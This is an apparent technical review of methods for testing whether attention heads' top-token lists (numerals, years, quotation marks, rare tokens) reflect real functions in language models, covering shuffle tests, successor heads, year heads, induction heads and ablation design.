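A frequency-matched shuffle tests whether a list contains more tokens of some kind than their frequency alone would predict. The nearest published example is for unembeddings rather than heads. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could recognise 35 word categories, such as animals, from the unembeddings of Pythia-160M. Because common words might be easier to classify for reasons unrelated to meaning, they also retrained the classifier after shuffling the category labels among tokens of similar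 frequency, length, norm and type. By step 1,000 of training, the classifier's results with the real labels were above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results for all 35 categories.

For a head's list of 50 output tokens, the same idea would work as follows.

1. Choose the property before looking at the list, for example "is a numeral", and count how many of the 50 tokens have it.
2. Count every vocabulary item in text like the model's training data, and sort the vocabulary into narrow frequency bands. If there are enough tokens, divide the bands further by unembedding norm.
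3. Within each band, shuffle the labels "numeral" and "not a numeral" among the tokens. Leave the head's scores as they are.
4. Count the tokens in the top 50 that now have the label "numeral".
5. Repeat the last two steps $B$ times. If $r$ of the shuffles give a count at least as high as the real one, the estimated probability is $(r+1)/(B+1)$.

Suppose a list of 50 tokens has 30 numerals. Numerals make up about a fiftieth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so 50 tokens drawn at random would include about one. If the list's tokens come mainly from fairly common frequency bands, and numerals make up a tenth of those bands, the shuffle would give about five. Frequency would then explain some of the 30 numerals, but not most of them.

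The shuffle gives too small a probability when the labelled tokens cluster. It spreads the label across unrelated tokens, whereas real numerals may lie close together in the embedding space and enter the list as a group. The random-head baseline corrects this by counting numerals in the lists of random heads, using the real embeddings. If 15% of random heads also had 30 numerals, clustering would be enough to explain the count, even if no shuffle came close to 30.

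A frequency-matched shuffle is nearly useless for a list of function words. Few other tokens are as common as "the" and "of", so the shuffle mostly exchanges function words for one another or for punctuation. It can show whether a head selects prepositions over equally common commas, but not whether the head selects tokens because they are function words or because they are common.

No published study of attention heads seems to have applied this shuffle to a top-token list. The closest are *BERTology Meets Biology*, which shuffles attention weights between positions, and *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which shuffles the labels of heads within each layer. The second shuffles within layers because heads in the same layer read the same input, and a test that treated them as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

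Any of these tests is misleading if you run it on many heads and report only the most striking result. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so at a threshold of 5% about 19 would pass by luck. One correction is to divide the threshold by the number of heads, which gives 0.00013, but measuring a probability that small would take about 7,700 shuffles. The list of numerals from head 9 in layer 0 stands out because it is so extreme, so a fair comparison would make lists for 384 random heads, pick the one with the most numerals, and repeat this many times to see how often it has as many numerals as the real list.

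## Testing whether a list of numbers or common words reflects a real function

A head whose list contains far more numerals than chance would produce may still do nothing with numbers when the model runs. To find out whether it does, you need to know how the head responds to particular tokens, where it attends, and how the model's predictions change without it. For some heads with lists full of numbers, such tests have given good evidence of a function involving numbers.

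### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe attention heads that promote the next item in a series, such as "4" when the input is "3" or "Tuesday" when it is "Monday". They found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model. GPT-2 large, for example, has none.

The search for successor heads used eight series: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the letters, and the days and months, both in full and abbreviated. It scored items with each head's token-pair matrix, using the first feed-forward layer's output in place of the embeddings. A head gets a token right if the next item scores higher than every other item in the same series. It counts as a successor head if it gets more than half of the tokens right.

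A head that wrote only a default output couldn't score well on this test. Its highest-scoring token in each series would be the same for every input. If that token were "Thursday" among the days, for example, the head would be right only for "Wednesday". It could get at most 8 of about 290 tokens right, or 3%.

The test has gaps. "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the other days, so thousands of unrelated tokens could outscore it. Numbers also make up about two-thirds of the tokens, so a head that was right on three-quarters of the numbers and nothing else would pass.

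Gould and colleagues looked most closely at head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, whose score was eight times as high as that of any other head in the model. To check whether the model had already computed the next item before this head, they used a trained decoder to read a prediction directly from the output of the first feed-forward layer. Less than 1% of the predictions were the next item. Many instead completed common phrases, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

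The vectors that the head reads seem to hold an item's place in its series separately from the series itself:

$$x_{\text{February}} \approx v_{2} + v_{\text{month}}$$

Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps, one to extract a token's place in its series and one to extract the series itself. When they combined the place of one token with the series of another, the result decoded to the right token for every pair they had held out of training. They had also left Roman numerals out of the training data, and the method worked for those too, except for I, V and X, which are also ordinary letters. But when they passed the combined vectors through the successor head, it didn't always promote the next item, so the maps don't isolate exactly what the head uses.

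They then used sparse autoencoders to split the vectors into components. For each number, they looked for the component whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit had the same most important component. When they passed the component for one digit through the head, the head promoted numbers ending in the next digit.

A simple classifier that Gould and colleagues trained to read the last digit of numbers supported this result. The directions it learned resembled the autoencoder's components, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. It also correctly gave the last digit of the token's position in its sequence for 94 of 102 other tokens, including months and Roman numerals.

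Fu and colleagues' warning about number frequencies doesn't fully apply to this head, because frequency alone would not explain why the component for one digit makes it promote the next digit.

To test the components causally, Gould and colleagues edited the head's input. They took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the component for 5 and added the component for 7:

$$x_{\text{fifth}} - k f_5 + k f_7$$

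The head then promoted "eighth" over the other ordinals. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, and for the numbers 20 to 29, two-thirds of those edits gave a result that was ten too high. The edits didn't work for days or letters.

The head generally favours later items in a series over earlier ones, which the digit components don't account for. This tendency could also make its top list look like a jumble of ordinals, because "first" would appear with "third" and "tenth" as well as "second", even though the head orders them correctly.

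Gould and colleagues also ran the model on 128 passages from the Pile, each 512 tokens long. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the prediction with its average to find the places where head 0 in layer 12 helped the correct token more than any other head did. The correct token was the next item in a series in 43% of these places and a later item in 19%. In another 24% it was part of an acronym, such as "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (". A list full of numbers would therefore reflect one of the head's main functions but leave out another, completing acronyms.

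The 43% depends on a fairly loose rule that counts a case as succession if the correct token follows any of the five tokens the head attends to most. A more focused test used 64 numbered lists and similar sequences from real text, where the model had to give the next number or letter. The successor head had the largest effect of any head in all 64 cases. This is strong evidence that the model uses the head for counting, although it doesn't show that the model would fail without it.

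### Heads that link years

Elhelo and Geva looked for heads that map a year to the next, such as 1958 to 1959. In Pythia 12B, 22 heads passed the usual 15% threshold for the top ten outputs, and the best head was right for every pair.

A head with a default output couldn't pass this test. If it always promoted the same ten years, it would be right for at most 7% of the 147 pairs in the Pythia dataset.

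But a head that copies could also pass the year test. If the vectors for neighbouring years are close together, a head that copies "1958" will also promote 1957 and 1959. Many of the heads in GPT-2 medium that other researchers had identified as copying names passed it. Gould and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring the next item to outscore both the original token and its other neighbours.

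The scores computed from the weights agree fairly well with the heads' outputs when the model runs. Across the heads of Pythia 12B, the correlation was 0.90 when each head could attend only to the year and 0.78 when it could attend freely. For years that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, tested with a single prompt, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.60, respectively.

To see whether the model relies on these heads, Elhelo and Geva gave it two examples, 1300 followed by 1301 and 1000 followed by 1001, then a new year to continue from. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. They also tested whether removing the year heads affected tasks that used other relations.

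| Model | Heads removed | Year task, intact | Year heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, intact | Other tasks, year heads removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 12B | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 52 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 xl | 54 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

In the Pythia models, this is good evidence that the heads as a group matter specifically for the year task. The evidence from GPT-2 xl is weaker because accuracy on the only control task also fell by more than a third.

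None of these results establishes what any single head does. In Pythia 12B, at least 34 of the 56 heads scored too low to count as year heads. The random heads also came from anywhere in the model, while the heads that Elhelo and Geva link to their relations are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so random heads from those layers would have been a fairer comparison.

### Why it matters that the years change

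Head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia 6.9B links "Roosevelt" and "Edison" to years from their times, and it does the same for other names. "FDR" leads to 1943, 1942 and 1941. "Napoleon" leads to 1800. The fragment "afka", presumably from "Kafka", leads to 1908, 1912 and 1916, and "oslov", as in "Czechoslovakia", leads to 1968 and other years in the 1960s.

To rule out the default output formally, compare two sources and two outputs at once:

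$$(M_{s,t} - M_{s,t'}) - (M_{s',t} - M_{s',t'}) = (e_s - e_{s'})\,W_{OV}\,(u_t - u_{t'})$$

Let $s$ and $s'$ be "Roosevelt" and "Napoleon", and let $t$ and $t'$ be 1943 and 1800. The default output cancels because it is the same for both names. Anything that raises a whole row also cancels, because it is the same for both years. If the result is positive, the head favours 1943 over 1800 more strongly for Roosevelt than for Napoleon.

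A positive result isn't quite enough, because one name might only produce a stronger version of the same output. A reversal is more convincing, with 1943 ranking above 1800 for Roosevelt and below it for Napoleon. A single strong direction could produce such a reversal, but it allows only two rankings, each the reverse of the other. It therefore can't explain all of this head's separate lists for the 1860s, the early twentieth century, the 1940s and the 1960s.

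Copying doesn't explain them well either. A copying head that read "Roosevelt" should put "Roosevelt" or another form of the name at the top, but the five highest outputs are all years. ("Napoleon" does appear among its own top five.)

The dates are approximate. The fragment "taire", probably from "Voltaire", leads to 1840, 1850 and 1800, although Voltaire died in 1778. "Lantern" leads to 1870, 1880 and 1930, along with "Depression" and "railroad". This suggests a loose association with a period rather than stored dates.

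Elhelo and Geva didn't report an ablation of this head, so its weights are the only evidence that it links people to years. Those weights are much better evidence than a uniform list of years would be, but they don't show that the head attends to "Roosevelt" when the model has to predict a date.

### The number lists of induction heads

The number lists that Yamagiwa and colleagues found for induction heads in GPT-2 small are harder to interpret because they come only from the heads' output weights, so there are no source tokens to vary.

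Yamagiwa and colleagues label six heads as induction heads: heads 0, 1 and 5 in layer 5, head 9 in layer 6, and heads 2 and 10 in layer 7. To measure induction, they repeated strings of 100 random tokens and recorded how much attention each head gave from a repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence. Five of the six heads scored between 0.85 and 0.94. Head 0 in layer 5 scored 0.43, so its label is less secure.

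An induction head should be able to copy any token, so it isn't obvious why numbers should stand out. Several explanations are possible, and each predicts a different result in a further test.

| Possible explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Numerals lie close together, and the head's output space happens to include their common direction | Random spaces of the same size often give number lists too |
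| The final layer normalisation's bias has affected the calculation | The numbers disappear when you leave out the bias |
| The head's default output raises or lowers numerals | The head changes the scores of all numerals by a similar amount, whichever token it attends to |
| The head copies numerals more strongly than other tokens | In repeated random text, it raises a repeated numeral more than an equally common word |
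| The head also helps with counting | After attending to "7", it raises "8" more than other numerals |

Attention heads might plausibly copy numerals more strongly than other tokens. Context often narrows down the next word but gives little information about an exact figure, so copying an earlier token helps prediction more when that token is a number. This is only a guess, but Yamagiwa and colleagues could begin to test it by calculating attention and output separately for numerals and other tokens in the repeated strings they already have.

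Their totals of what each head promoted across OpenWebText made little sense, as expected for an induction head. When a passage has no repetition, the head has nothing to copy and may attend mostly to the first token. The totals then mainly reflect what the head writes when it isn't copying.

The test might work if it kept only the positions where the head gives most of its attention to the token it should copy, and subtracted the head's average output before checking which tokens it promotes. If numerals still stood out among equally common tokens, stronger copying would become the more likely explanation. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest using specially designed inputs instead, which would also avoid cases where the head is idle.

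### A copying head with quotation marks at the top

A small transformer trained on Nietzsche's writings, one character at a time, shows how a convincing list can suggest the wrong function. The model has six layers of four heads. One head in the last layer stood out in a test for copying, which uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of its token-pair matrix:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Re}(\lambda_i)}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

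A positive eigenvalue means that, for some combination of characters, the head's output points in the same direction as its input. This head scored 0.615, and the next highest score among the 24 heads was 0.35.

The diagonal of the matrix gives the effect of each character on its own score. Dividing each entry by the lengths of the character's embedding and unembedding made the copying pattern clearer, so long vectors weren't causing it. The quotation mark ranked first, at 0.594, which suggested that the head might raise the score of a closing quotation mark after an opening one.

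However, on a few hand-written sentences, the head mostly attended to the character that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one. When "dog" replaced "cat", its attention moved to the letter in the same position in the new word. The head was therefore doing induction, and the quotation mark was just one of the characters it could copy.

The weights for brackets looked even more like grammar. Attending to an opening bracket raised the score of a closing one by 0.556, while attending to a closing bracket lowered the scores of both kinds. But the head attended to the latest bracket whether or not it still needed closing. In "A (B (C) D", it gave more attention to the bracket before "C", which is already closed, than to the one before "B", which is still open.

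This rules out that the head tracks nested brackets, at least on these few examples. The bracket weights could still be useful in text without nesting, where a head that attends to the latest bracket would correctly make a closing bracket more likely when one is due and less likely afterwards. The head's attention to brackets may be too weak for this to matter, and an ablation on ordinary text could settle that.

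### Heads that respond to rare tokens

Some heads respond to frequency itself. The best-known example is a head in the first layer of translation models that points to the rarest token in a sentence. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* reports this behaviour for translation from English into Russian, German and French. In the model trained on film subtitles, the head pointed to one of the two rarest tokens in 83% of eligible sentences, compared with just over half in models trained on a standard set of translation texts.

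Common words can't distort these figures by appearing often, because tokens are compared only within each sentence, where each has one chance to receive the highest attention. In a 20-token sentence, a head attending at random would give its highest attention to one of the two rarest tokens only 10% of the time.

But the head might be responding to something that correlates with rarity. Rare tokens are more likely to be names and nouns, while the most common tokens are mostly function words and punctuation, so a head that attended to names would often attend to the rarest token too. To test which explanation is right, you could replace a rare noun with a common one, such as "ferret" with "dog", without changing the rest of the sentence. The head's attention should move to whichever token is now the rarest if it responds to frequency, but stay on the replaced noun if it responds to nouns.

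You could also compare tokens that are about equally common. A head that tracks only frequency should treat a name and a verb alike if they occur equally often. It would be a mistake to look for a theme in the meanings of the words on such a head's list.

### Running the tests in order

Tests that need only the weights are a sensible first step, because they can reveal a simple explanation for a list before you run the model.

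| Test | Result if the head has the function | Result if the list is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the source token | The promoted tokens change in a sensible way | Much the same tokens come first for every source |
| Check attention | The head attends to the listed sources when they are relevant | It rarely attends to them, or attends to any token in the same position |
| Compare outputs | The head raises the expected tokens in the running model | It raises them everywhere, or hardly at all |
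| Remove the head | The correct token loses probability compared with similar tokens | Nothing changes, or all similar tokens change together |
| Use control tasks | Unrelated tasks barely change | Unrelated tasks suffer about as much |

A uniform list can reflect a real function. For example, a head might attend only to currency signs and promote numerals whenever it does. Its rows would all look alike, but its attention would show when it was active, and removing it would make the model worse at predicting prices. Conversely, the character model's head had quite different outputs for different characters, yet its weights suggested a rule for quotation marks that it didn't follow.

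To test a QK list, you would vary the current token instead of the source token. The numerals listed for head 9 in layer 0 of GPT-2 medium would be stronger evidence of a real function if the preferred numeral changed with the current numeral. If every current token gave the same ranking, the list would reflect only a general preference for certain keys. To check attention, you would then place numerals and equally common words at the same distances from the current token, so that position can't explain any difference.

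Subtracting a head's average output before comparing outputs avoids a false positive: a head that always raises the logits of years slightly would otherwise seem to respond correctly in every passage about history. Comparing sentences that differ in a single token gives clearer evidence. If changing "Roosevelt" to "Napoleon" shifted the Pythia head's output from the 1940s towards 1800, that would show that the link in its weights also operates when the model runs.

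The result of an ablation depends on how you remove the head. Elhelo and Geva set outputs to zero, which removes both the default output and what varies with the text. Gould and colleagues replaced the successor head's output with its average, which removes what varies but keeps most of the default output. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of every year and another 0.3 to the score of the correct one. Setting its output to zero removes both, while replacing it with an average that contains only the constant 0.5 removes just the 0.3.

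If the head added only the constant 0.5, replacing it with its average would change nothing. Setting it to zero would make every year less likely compared with other words, but wouldn't change the odds of one year against another. It therefore helps to measure both the total probability of all years and the correct year's share of it, because an artefact of the default output can affect only the total.

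A head may have the function even if removing it has little effect, because other heads may do the same work. In a search for heads that map words to their opposites, the head that scored highest based on its weights had the largest effect in only two of the four models tested by ablation. Removing a group of heads together avoids the problem of overlap but makes it harder to tell what each one contributes.

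Control tasks are most useful when they resemble the main task. For a head that seems to add one to a year, the best control would be copying a year unchanged. If removing the head prevented the model from giving the next year but left copying intact, that would be good evidence of counting. If both failed, the head might only carry information about the year to the end of the prompt. For a head that seems to promote common words, unrelated passages are a poor control because they all contain common words, so a real function would affect them too. A better test would be whether removing the head worsens predictions mainly for common words, and more so in the contexts where the head is most active.
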